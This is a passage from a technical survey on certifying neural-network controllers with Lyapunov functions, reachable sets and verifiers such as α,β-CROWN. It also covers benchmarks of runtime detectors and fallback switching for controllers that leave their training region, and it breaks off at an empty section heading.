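For a neural network, nobody knows a suitable $V$ in advance. Engineers therefore often make $V$ a second network and train the two together, a method called counterexample-guided synthesis. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a loop of this kind:

1. Propose a controller and a function $V$. Subtracting each network's output at zero makes both exactly zero at the target, and a short first round of training gives $V$ the shape of a bowl.
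2. Hold both networks fixed and search the domain for states where $V$ is too small or does not fall fast enough. One search method starts from many states and repeatedly moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse.
3. Add the violations to the training data and adjust both networks to remove them.
4. Repeat the search and the training until the search finds nothing.
5. Run a verifier over the whole domain. If it returns a violation, add states from around it to the data and go back to training.

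The releasing controller can serve as a first proposal on $[-1.5,1.5]$. A search that starts at 1.2 moves to the edge, because $\dot V$ increases with $x$, and there $\dot V=1.5$. Changing $V$ cannot help, because the state runs away when it starts at 1.5. Training has to change the controller so that it pushes harder than 1.5 there. If training produces the holding controller, which keeps $u=-2$, then $\dot V=-1.5$ at the edge and the check passes on the whole interval.

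The loop searches the whole domain for violations and trains on those it finds, so a controller certified this way has usually had training data from all over its certified region. The proof also covers the states between those training points, but it does not by itself show that the controller extrapolates.

The loop may never finish without a good first proposal. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, so they first teach the controller to copy a linear one designed from the equations. Li and colleagues tested the counterexample loop in their two-stage method, described earlier, which stretches its training box. Without the first stage, the loop produced no verifiable controller for a cart balancing a pole or for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The first stage alone produced controllers that succeeded in every simulation but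 never passed a search for violations of the Lyapunov conditions. With both stages, every run passed that search, and every run for the cart ended in a full proof.

### Interval solvers and bound propagation

A verifier has to prove that an inequality holds at infinitely many states. Many earlier studies used dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for a state that violates the inequality. If dReal can rule out every state, it has proved the inequality.

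dReal works with intervals, as Hu and colleagues describe. It computes a range that is certain to contain all values of the expression on a box. If the range has the right sign, the box passes. Otherwise dReal splits the box and tries again, until the pieces pass or become smaller than a set tolerance. For the releasing controller on $[1,1.2]$, the two terms of $\dot V=6x^2-8x$ have the ranges

$$6x^2\in[6,\,8.64],\qquad -8x\in[-9.6,\,-8],$$

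and their sum lies in $[-3.6,\,0.64]$. This is inconclusive, although the true range is $[-2,-0.96]$. The calculation is too pessimistic because it combines the largest $x^2$ with the smallest $x$, which cannot occur together. After one split, the ranges are $[-2.8,-0.74]$ on $[1,1.1]$ and $[-2.34,-0.16]$ on $[1.1,1.2]$, and both pieces pass.

Pessimistic ranges can also make dReal return a box that contains no real violation. Hu and colleagues sample states around the box and keep only those that break the conditions.

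Bound propagation keeps track of the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$. Since $x^2$ curves upwards, it lies below the straight line that joins its end points, which on $[1,1.2]$ is $2.2x-1.2$. Therefore

$$6x^2-8x\;\le\;6(2.2x-1.2)-8x\;=\;5.2x-7.2\;\le\;-0.96 ,$$

and the interval passes without a split.

The program α,β-CROWN applies this idea to neural networks. It bounds each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it. For example, a ReLU unit whose input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 3 stays below $0.75x+0.75$ and above $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The program combines these lines, working back from the output to the inputs, into a single linear bound on the whole expression, including the controller, the dynamics and $V$. The slopes of this bound determine which corner of a box has the worst value, so finding that value takes very little computation.

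One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. If the bound is inconclusive, the program splits the box along one side, such as the one with the largest product of slope and width. The method is fast mainly because a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. A run returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out.

A third approach, mixed-integer programming, uses a binary variable to encode exactly whether each ReLU unit is on or off. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify their networks this way, using α,β-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the dynamics. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues argue that such encodings and SMT solvers scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs, and that mixed-integer methods suit only certain networks.

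Interval-based solvers need a bounded domain. Hu and colleagues note that verification over all states is undecidable for expressions that contain sines or tanh units. A certificate of this type therefore covers only a finite box, however well the controller extrapolates beyond it.

The proof is also hard to check near the target, because $\dot V$ shrinks to zero there and a range computed around zero always includes zero. Hu and colleagues cut out a small ball around the target and analyse it separately, using a linear approximation plus a bound on the curvature of the dynamics. They estimate that bound by sampling states in the ball, so this step is less rigorous than the rest of the proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so their result does not establish convergence all the way to it. In their two-stage method, Li and colleagues cut out a small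 sublevel set instead of a ball or a box, and prove that every certified trajectory enters this set in finite time and never leaves it. In the systems for which they give its size, the set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

### Growing the domain during training

If an engineer trains and verifies a controller only within a fixed box, the certified region can never be larger than that box. The two-stage method avoids this limit by stretching its box during training, and a theorem by Zubov guides its choice of training states. One function that meets the theorem's conditions is

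$$W(x)=\tanh\!\Big(a\int_0^\infty\|\phi(t,x)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where $\phi(t,x)$ is the trajectory from $x$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the target over the whole run. If the state never comes back, the integral is infinite and $W=1$, so the states with $W<1$ are exactly the region of attraction. For the releasing controller with $a=1$ and $p=2$, $W$ is 0.46 at $x=1$, 0.92 at $x=1.3$ and 1 from $x=4/3$ outwards.

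The method trains $V$ to resemble $W$ and selects states on both sides of the current edge, some with $V$ clearly below 1 and some with $V$ close to 1. When Li and colleagues replaced this selection with random states from the box, no run succeeded on the cart or the planar quadrotor. The cart's region of attraction is such a small part of the final box that random samples almost always miss it. The training simulates each trajectory for only a short time and uses the network's own estimate for the rest.

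They compared the result with three earlier methods and report estimated regions of attraction with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from the earlier methods, and verification 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal's. The table lists the systems with a full proof. The volume ratios are based on the paper's averages over five training runs, and some are below the reported minimum of 5.

| System | State variables | Volume relative to best earlier method | Time, dReal | Time, α,β-CROWN |
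|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.9 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Mass on a rail | 2 | 2.3 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 6.0 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 3.8 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 5.1 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range | 2 | 5.0 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 330 | no answer | 76,443 s |

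The figure of 150,000 is an unproved volume for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables. Li and colleagues searched that region for violations and found none, but could not complete a formal proof. They did prove, in 58 hours of computing, that a state in a smaller sublevel set never leaves it, but this does not guarantee convergence to the target.

The same increase in each direction also produces a larger volume ratio in more dimensions. A factor of 150,000 in six dimensions corresponds to about 7 in each direction, and 330 in four dimensions to about 4. The earlier methods used fixed training boxes and were designed for discrete-time systems, so the comparison reflects more than how well each method trains a controller. In the double-integrator case, though, Li and colleagues' plots show the earlier method's region reaching the edge of its training box, which supports their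 view that the box limited the region.

Part of the speed comes from how the verifier sets the edge of the certified region. In earlier studies, researchers guessed a level $c$, ran the complete verification, and started again with a different guess. When this verifier finds a counterexample near the edge, it lowers $c$ just enough to exclude it. Pieces that have already passed stay valid because the new claim covers fewer states.

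### Certifying states outside the training box

Ledesma Martin and Pauli show that a certificate can also extend beyond the box used for training. After verifying a controller and $V$ on that box, their method checks successive rings around it, without changing either network, until one fails. The largest verified box determines a new, larger sublevel set.

The experiments used a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, with six forms of $V$ and five training runs for each. The table gives averages for three of those forms. The structured network is built to keep $V$ between two quadratic bowls. The box sizes are half-widths, so 12 means from $-12$ to 12 in both state variables.

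| System | Form of $V$ | Box, before and after | Certified area, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | structured network | 12, 28.2 | 132, 821 |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 12, 27.2 | 60, 324 |
| Pendulum | ordinary network | 12, 26.2 | 40, 194 |
| Path tracking | structured network | 3, 4.0 | 13.6, 24.2 |
| Path tracking | quadratic | 3, 6.4 | 12.1, 55.8 |
| Path tracking | ordinary network | 3, 3.8 | 9.8, 16.0 |

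This is direct evidence that the controller extrapolates well, since it was not trained on the outer rings. The innermost new ring is a partial exception, because training also sampled states from a somewhat enlarged box. The expansion took about two minutes for the pendulum and less than one minute for the vehicle.

The pendulum was a fairly easy case. Its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque gravity exerts on the pendulum, so it can overpower gravity at every angle. The controller is also a ReLU network that began as a copy of a linear controller, so straight-line extrapolation may have worked well, though the paper does not test this.

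On the path-tracking task, the quadratic $V$ did best outside the training box, although the structured network was slightly better inside it. A network $V$ has to extrapolate outside the box, as the controller does, and the check fails if either extrapolates badly. A quadratic has the same formula everywhere, so its shape far from the box is predictable.

Even after a successful check, most of the box can remain uncertified. The pendulum's training box has an area of 576, and the best form of $V$ certified only 132 of that on average, or 23%, because its sublevel sets were long and thin. In a single training run with tighter limits on the shape of $V$, the certified area rose to 262. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos address the same problem during training by scoring $V$ on the number of grid points in its largest valid sublevel set, which makes the size of the certified region the objective.

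### Reachable sets

If a system only has to avoid danger, an engineer can bound the states the controller might take it to. The reachable set of a group of states contains every state that the closed loop can get to from them, usually after one step. Verifiers can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute a larger one that is certain to contain it.

Suppose the releasing controller acts in steps of 0.1 time units, and the safe states are $|x|\le1.5$. Beyond $x=1$, each step takes $x$ to $1.3x-0.4$. The cell $[1.3,1.4]$ then leads to $[1.29,1.42]$, so all its states stay safe for one step. The cell $[1.4,1.5]$ leads to $[1.42,1.55]$, which is partly outside the safe set. Any safe start that becomes unsafe in one step must be in a cell that leads partly or wholly outside the safe set, so checking every cell gives a set of cells that contains all such starts.

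In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) built this calculation into training. Their simulated robot is a rectangle that must move through two rooms and a corridor without touching the walls. A network first learned from 500 safe trajectories, which left its behaviour elsewhere uncertain. The method then divided the robot's positions and orientations into cells, computed a reachable box for each, and added a penalty for every part of a box that lay outside the safe set. It split cells further only where their boxes extended too far outside that set. For one network this took 6,990 cells, about half as many as a uniform grid with the same resolution.

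After 50 rounds of retraining, the total volume that stuck out had fallen by 84.6% for the larger network design with fine cells, 54.4% for the same design with coarser cells, and 30.9% for a smaller network with fine cells. All three controllers fit the original trajectories slightly worse, with training loss rising by 6% to 7%. None of them became provably safe, but the method measured how far each one fell short over the whole workspace.

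The remaining volume measures where the robot might end up, although Vlantis and colleagues describe it as a bound on the volume of starting states that may escape. If the closed loop brings states closer together, a large set of starting states can end up in a small unsafe volume. The cells give the bound on starting states, and the number of cells with a violation fell less than the remaining volume did, by 31.6%, 15.3% and 9.5%.

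A bound for one step also does not cover a whole run. In the example, a start at 1.4 passes the one-step check but leaves the safe set on the fourth step. The engineer can conclude that the system stays safe forever only if every cell passes, because each step then ends in a cell that has also passed.

Alternatively, a verifier can compute the reachable set step by step, but its errors accumulate. From $[-0.5,0.5]$, the controller $u=-2x$ shrinks the state by 10% per step. A calculation that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent gives bounds of 0.65 after one step and 0.845 after two, while the true bounds are 0.45 and 0.405. Starting from smaller cells reduces the error, and so does bound propagation, which tracks how $u$ depends on $x$.

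### Errors in the model and the sensors

A certificate is a theorem about particular equations, so it may not apply to a machine that follows different ones. The proof for the releasing controller covers $|x|\le1.2$ when $\dot x=x+u$. If the true system is $\dot x=1.5x+u$, the controller fails from the certified starting points beyond $8/7$, or about 1.14.

An engineer who knows how wrong the model might be can include that uncertainty in the check. For $\dot x=ax+u$, the condition $\dot V<0$ holds everywhere on $[-1.2,1.2]$ except at the target whenever $a<4/3$. Treating $a$ as an extra input with a range from 0.7 to 1.3 would therefore give a single certificate that covers every system in that range.

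Published proofs often apply to an approximate model of the system. Hu and colleagues estimate the dynamics from data and assume that a known list of functions contains every term in the true equations. For noisy data, an extended version of their method requires the Lyapunov conditions to hold for every model consistent with the data. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify a model of the pendulum that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds. A stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This makes verification easier because the network contains no sines or cosines, but the proof does not cover the difference between the network and the quadrotor.

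A Lyapunov proof also assumes that the target is a rest point, so the controller's output there must be exactly what keeps the system still. Li and colleagues tested the controllers published with an earlier method and found that none met this requirement. The controller for a mass on a rail applied a force of 0.37 at the target, where the correct force is zero, so the claimed guarantee of convergence was invalid.

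Sensor errors make the controller's input differ from the true state. If a sensor reads 0.1 too high, the controller $u=-2x$ applies $-2(x+0.1)$, and the state settles at $-0.2$ instead of zero. Further out, the margin can disappear. At $x=1.2$, a reading that is 0.2 too high makes the releasing controller ease off so much that the state stops moving inwards. As with an uncertain model, the verifier can add the error as an input with a known range, but this makes the problem larger and usually shrinks the certified region.

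With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes a probability. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, require $V$ to fall on average, after adding a term for the noise. From a start $x_0$ in the sublevel set with level $c$, the state then reaches the target without leaving the set with probability at least

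$$1-\frac{V(x_0)}{c}.$$

Suppose random shocks of strength $0.5|x|$ act on the system with the releasing controller. $V=x^2$ still falls on average throughout $|x|\le1.2$, so $c=1.44$. The formula guarantees a success rate of 75% from $x=0.6$ but only 16% from $x=1.1$, though the true rates may be much higher. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the target. It does in this example, but many real disturbances, such as wind, don't vanish there.

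### High dimensions and states without a proof

The number of boxes to check can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into 100 parts gives 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six. Adaptive splitting avoids most of them, but verification time in Li and colleagues' experiments still rose from about four seconds for two variables to 21 hours for four. Their systems run in continuous time, where $\dot V$ contains products of the slope of $V$ and the dynamics, and straight-line bounds on products are loose.

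For a full quadrotor with 12 state variables, the evidence had to come from simulation. More than a million trajectories that started inside the proposed region all converged. If the starting states were a random sample of that region, a failure rate above about three in a million would be unlikely. Yet longer searches kept finding states where $V$ violated the Lyapunov conditions. These states rule out a proof with that $V$, but the quadrotor may still converge from them, because $V$ can rise briefly along a trajectory that converges.

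For the same reason, a controller can keep working beyond the edge of its certified region. The releasing controller works up to 1.33, although the certificate stops at 1.2. The gap can be far larger. Li and colleagues certified a bounded region for the mass on a rail, although a simple clipped linear controller can bring that system back from every state. A check may fail or remain unfinished because the controller is bad, $V$ is unsuitable, or the verifier's bounds are too loose. A counterexample rules out only loose bounds, and a simulation from that state can help show whether the problem is the controller or $V$. For starting states that no certificate covers, engineers have to rely on tests or on an alarm while the machine is running.

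## Benchmarks of detectors that warn when a controller leaves its training region

Where no proof applies, an engineer can add a detector, a program that computes a score at every step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), detectors scale to larger systems than proofs done in advance but give weaker guarantees. The alarm has to come while the system can still recover, and false alarms have to be rare enough that operators don't learn to ignore the detector.

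### Four signals

The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) gives formulas for the usual scores, all of which depend on a record of fault-free runs.

One score is the distance from the current state $x$ to the recorded states, measured relative to their spread:

$$z=(x-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the recorded states, $\Sigma$ is their covariance, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse numerically stable. This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For states spread evenly over $[-1,1]$ the variance is $1/3$, so with $\lambda=0$ the score is $3x^2$, which is 3 at the edge and 5.9 at $x=1.4$. The formula suits a single, roughly elliptical cloud of states. If the recorded states all lie near $-1$ and $+1$, the midpoint gets the lowest score even though no recorded state is near it.

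Estimating the density of the recorded states avoids that mistake. A kernel density estimate places a small bump $B_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ recorded states $r_j$ and averages the heights of the bumps at $x$:

$$q(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}B_h(x-r_j),\qquad z=-\log\big(q(x)+\epsilon\big).$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. With many state variables, even familiar states lie far apart, so the estimate needs a very large record to be accurate.

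The other two scores use networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Suppose $M$ networks learn from different random samples of the record and make predictions $\hat s^{(m)}$ with average $\bar s$. Their disagreement is

$$z=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big\|\hat s^{(m)}-\bar s\big\|^2 .$$

The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere. But this score is calculated without comparing their predictions to what the machine did next. If a motor weakens while the state is familiar, all the networks may make the same wrong prediction.

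Prediction error makes that comparison. In the version called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), each network draws $K$ possible next states, and the score is the smallest error among all the draws:

$$z=\min_{m,k}\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2 .$$

A detector based on a dynamics model's prediction error responds to changed dynamics, even at familiar states, but it can miss a new state whose dynamics are easy to predict. A mass on a rail follows the same equations at 1,000 metres as at 10, so a good model may predict its motion accurately while the controller pushes it the wrong way.

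### Turning a noisy score into an alarm

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over several steps. If $e_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $\nu$ its normal average, the test tracks

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift down towards zero in normal operation. With $\nu=0$ and $k=0.5$, the readings 0.2, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.8 give sums of 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5. None of these readings is remarkable alone, but the sum keeps growing.

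Suppose the readings are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and a fault moves their mean from 0 to 1. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) states a general result that a threshold of $h=\ln\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ readings before a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) derives an expected delay after a real fault of roughly $\ln\gamma$ divided by the information in each reading. That information is $1/2$ in this example (half the square of the shift), so the delay is about 9 readings for $\gamma=100$ and 18 for $\gamma=10{,}000$. Raising $\gamma$ from 100 to 10,000 therefore doubles the delay and makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. A shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

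An alarm based on single readings does much worse than CUSUM. It needs a threshold of 3.7 to average 10,000 readings between false alarms, and only about one reading in 300 is that high after the fault. According to *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), Lorden proved that for independent readings CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of any test with the same bound on false alarms.

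Readings from a closed loop are rarely independent, and their normal level can change during a run. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each situation. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this for driving modes, and its detector had shorter delays than one with a global threshold, without a higher rate of false alarms.

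### OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on one trained controller for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four possible actions. They fitted each detector to 30 clean flights by this controller, then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of shift. Each test flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the shift began at step 166.

The suite has three other detectors besides the four scores above and CUSUM. An autoencoder compresses a state and measures the reconstruction error, a second detector uses summary statistics of a window of recent states, and a third estimates how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate (Lyapunov divergence).

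Five of the shifts edit the record of a finished flight, so the controller never reacted to them. These edits add noise, set readings to zero, shuffle readings in time, abruptly change the average and spread of all readings, or delay readings by up to ten steps. The other four shifts act on the spacecraft during the flight. A stuck actuator repeats an old action, and dynamics scaling multiplies every change of state by a constant. Of the remaining two, one applies the scaling only when the main engine fires, and the other increases it gradually over 200 steps.

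The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the fault is higher than a randomly chosen clean score. A detector that does no better than chance gets 0.5. Many scores rise during a flight even if nothing goes wrong, so Mittag and colleagues take the clean scores from the same time steps of a matching flight without the fault. Comparing later scores with earlier ones in the same flight gave Lyapunov divergence an AUROC of 0.90 on flights with a fault, but also 0.81 on flights without one. Against matching clean flights, it scored 0.54.

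The table lists the detector with the highest AUROC for each shift. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. Delays use each detector's preset threshold, and a detector that never raises an alarm gets the maximum delay of 334 steps.

| Shift | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Its delay (steps) | Shortest delay of any detector |
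|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jump in all readings | density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 | 73 |
| Stuck actuator | density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 | 32 |
| Scaled dynamics | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 27 |
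| Scaled only with main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 146 |
| Gradual scaling | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 81 |

The detectors mostly missed late readings and the main-engine fault. A late reading shows an ordinary earlier state, so distance and density scores cannot distinguish it from a current reading. For the main-engine fault, PEDM had the best AUROC but raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. The shortest delays for these two shifts mean little because they came from detectors with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.47, many of whose alarms were probably false.

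Averaged over the nine shifts, PEDM had the highest AUROC (0.874), followed by window statistics (0.839), density (0.730), disagreement (0.720), the autoencoder (0.705), Mahalanobis distance (0.649) and CUSUM (0.495). PEDM also had the longest average delay, 272 steps, because its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of clean flights. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a timely warning. Small faults were hard to rank above clean steps. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when every change of state was enlarged by 15%, compared with 0.93 when the changes were 2.2 times their normal size.

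The benchmark only indirectly tests whether detectors can tell that a controller has left its training region. None of its shifts starts the spacecraft in an unusual state under the usual physics, though the stuck actuator and the scaled dynamics can drive it into one. The detectors also learned what is normal from the finished controller's flights, so they would treat a state as new if the controller learned to handle it early in training but no longer visits it. The labels record whether a fault was present, not whether the landing failed.

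### More environments and a simpler detector

One spacecraft and one controller are a narrow basis for ranking detectors. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), published in November by the same researchers, compares 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained controllers in each. Its new detector, ACTI, uses one network to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict in the reverse direction, then scores unusual differences between the two fits. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, ahead of PEDM at 0.917. Density scored only 0.715, although it had been the best detector for two of the shifts in the July study.

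Removing the backward network made no statistically distinguishable difference to the AUROC and brought alarms about two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend this version over their main method. Most of the measured gain came from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, which raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for shifts of medium strength but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Correcting for the score's normal level at each time step and including the action also helped.

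These averages leave out the hard cases because they cover only the four of nine shifts whose strength the researchers could control in all six environments: noise, zeroed readings, the jump in all readings and the stuck actuator. The researchers could control the strength of late readings in two environments, where the best AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.72. They could also do so in two environments for faults tied to particular actions, where the best detector's AUROC was 0.90 on the video game Breakout but only 0.65 on a swinging two-link arm.

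ACTI took 11.1 steps on average to raise an alarm, at a threshold that about 5% of clean steps exceeded. That is faster than an alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps, which would take 19 steps on average. But at that threshold, a fault-free run of 1,000 steps would contain about 50 alarm steps, far too many for an automatic shutdown. CUSUM took 183 steps, although it is optimal for independent readings. The version tested here accumulates deviations of the state itself, and because these wander during normal operation, the detector probably needed a high threshold to limit false alarms.

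Rankings also change with the type of disturbance. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two statistics for each state variable over the last ten steps, the mean and the newest value's similarity to the others. On a pole-balancing task with time-correlated sensor noise, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.96, while PEDM's was 0.51 to 0.62. On a simulated reaching arm with strong noise in its actions, PEDM scored 0.99 and DEEDEE 0.65. DEEDEE took about two seconds to train and PEDM four minutes. However, the study compares scores before and after the fault within the same run, so some of the AUROCs may partly reflect the normal drift that misled the Lyapunov detector.

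### New states and failing controllers

The one-dimensional system from the opening example, $\dot x=x+u$ with $|u|\le2$, separates novelty from failure. Both controllers trained on $[-1,1]$.

| | Controller recovers | Controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | either controller at 0.5 | either controller at 0.5, if the dynamics become $\dot x=2.5x+u$ |
| New state | holding controller at 1.5 | releasing controller at 1.5 |

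A distance score depends only on $x$, so it can't distinguish the two controllers at 1.5. It also warns too late when the dynamics change. Starting from 0.5 under $\dot x=2.5x+u$, the state grows as $0.5e^{0.5t}$ and leaves the training region after 1.39 time units. But no controller can recover the system from beyond 0.8 under these dynamics, and the state passes 0.8 after 0.94 time units, so an alarm at the edge of the training region comes 0.45 time units too late. Prediction error could give a warning almost immediately, because the state moves outward when the model predicts it will move inward.

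Detectors for robot arms that learned from demonstrations make the opposite mistake of raising alarms during successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores, including density, clustering distance and the consistency of successive plans. They used successful runs to set the alarm threshold for each moment through conformal prediction, which limits how often a new successful run under the same conditions sets off an alarm. The best score for each simulated task averaged about 76% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. If both shares were 76% and one run in twenty failed, about one alarm in seven would come from a run that fails.

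That limit on false alarms does not hold when conditions change. On real robot arms with unfamiliar starting scenes, most scores did worse with thresholds set on familiar scenes, sometimes flagging nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have reflected a real decline in performance.

Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions. *SAFE* (2025) calls it too restrictive to count every unseen situation as a failure when robots are meant to handle new tasks, and trains its detector on both successful and failed runs. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that novelty-based detectors tend to flag runs as failures too early. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when both novelty and the policy's uncertainty about its next actions are high, so a robot can continue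 in a new scene if its actions are consistent.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides failures into erratic behaviour, which shows up as abrupt changes in the policy's planned actions, and steady actions that don't accomplish the task. To detect the second kind, it uses a vision-language model to assess progress from images. Letting either detector raise the alarm catches more failures, but their false alarms can also add up.

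### How much time an alarm leaves

Suppose a shove moves the state to 1.4 while the releasing controller is in charge. There $\dot x=3x-4$, so the distance from the rest point at $4/3$ grows as $e^{3t}$, and the state reaches a position $b$ after

$$t=\frac13\ln\frac{b-4/3}{1.4-4/3}.$$

For $b=2$ this is $\frac13\ln10\approx0.77$ time units. After that, no fallback can bring the system back. A fallback with a smaller region of attraction leaves less time. For example, a backup motor with a maximum force of 1.6 can recover the system only from $|x|<1.6$.

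| Alarm at $x$ | Time left, fallback with force 2 | Time left, fallback with force 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 1.7 | 0.20 | too late |

Detection delay uses up part of the same available time. If the control loop runs every 0.05 time units, 0.77 time units is about 15 steps. A detector that needs 11 steps to reach its threshold, as ACTI did on very different machines, would raise the alarm at $x=1.68$. That would leave 0.22 time units to spare for the stronger fallback but would be too late for the weaker one. An engineer can therefore judge whether a delay in steps is safe only by comparing it with the speed of the particular system.

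### Switching to a fallback controller

The standard design for such a switch is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler trusted controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the trusted controller typically halts the machine or performs some other simple safe operation. Halting works for a wheeled robot, but it does not stop a pole from falling.

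The decision module can use the fallback's region of attraction, or the part of it that engineers have certified, instead of a novelty score. Call this region $\mathcal A$. At each step, the module predicts the state $x'$ that the learned controller's proposed action would lead to. If $x'$ is in $\mathcal A$, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over at once, while the system is still in $\mathcal A$. As long as the system starts in $\mathcal A$ and the predictions are right, the fallback can always recover it.

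When the holding controller is the learned one and full braking is the fallback, this rule never intervenes at 1.5, because the predicted state is closer to the target. With the releasing controller and steps of 0.1, it intervenes once the state passes about 1.83. The rule thus avoids the false alarms of a distance score, but it never lets the learned controller run outside $\mathcal A$, even where that controller would have worked perfectly. A small or overly cautious estimate of $\mathcal A$ therefore causes early switches to the fallback.

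The prediction also has to be accurate. If the true system is $\dot x=1.1x+u$, no controller can recover it from beyond 1.82, so a switch at 1.83 is too late. Predicting ten steps ahead instead of one moves the switch to about 1.37, which leaves a comfortable margin for a 10% model error.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*) had the same problem with a wheeled robot that has to stay within one metre of a path. Their fallback is a simple path-following rule. They computed its safe region in advance for different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the rule. At each step, the decision module uses only the curvatures that lie ahead. They tested the system by reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds.

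In simulations that used the same equations as the safe region, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. A more realistic simulator added wheel slip and sensor noise, and there the one-step rule failed:

| Steps predicted ahead | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 3.3 m |
| 5 | 1.0 to 1.2 m |
| 10 | 0.7 to 0.8 m |
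| 15 | 0.4 to 0.5 m |

The ranges cover two versions of the fallback and three settings for handing control back. On the physical robot, even ten steps were not always enough. The required margin came from trial and error, so the original proof doesn't cover it.

Jäger and colleagues also combined the two versions of the fallback controller. One drives at 1 metre per second and has the larger safe region, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and recovers faster. In the idealised simulations, the slow version alone took over at an average deviation of 0.41 metres, and the fast version alone at 0.39 metres. With both available, the main controller kept control up to an average deviation of 0.44 metres, because the decision module needs only one fallback that can still recover the robot. The module can start with the slow version and switch to the fast one once the state is inside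 the latter's safe region.

The learned controller must not take back control until the state is inside its region of attraction, which for the one-dimensional system means below $4/3$. If full braking brings the state back only to 1.35 before the releasing controller takes over, the state moves outward again, and the two controllers can alternate indefinitely. Since the region of attraction is usually unknown, Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is inside a small region close to the path, where the learned controller is most likely to encounter states similar to those in its training.

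## Tests on real machines

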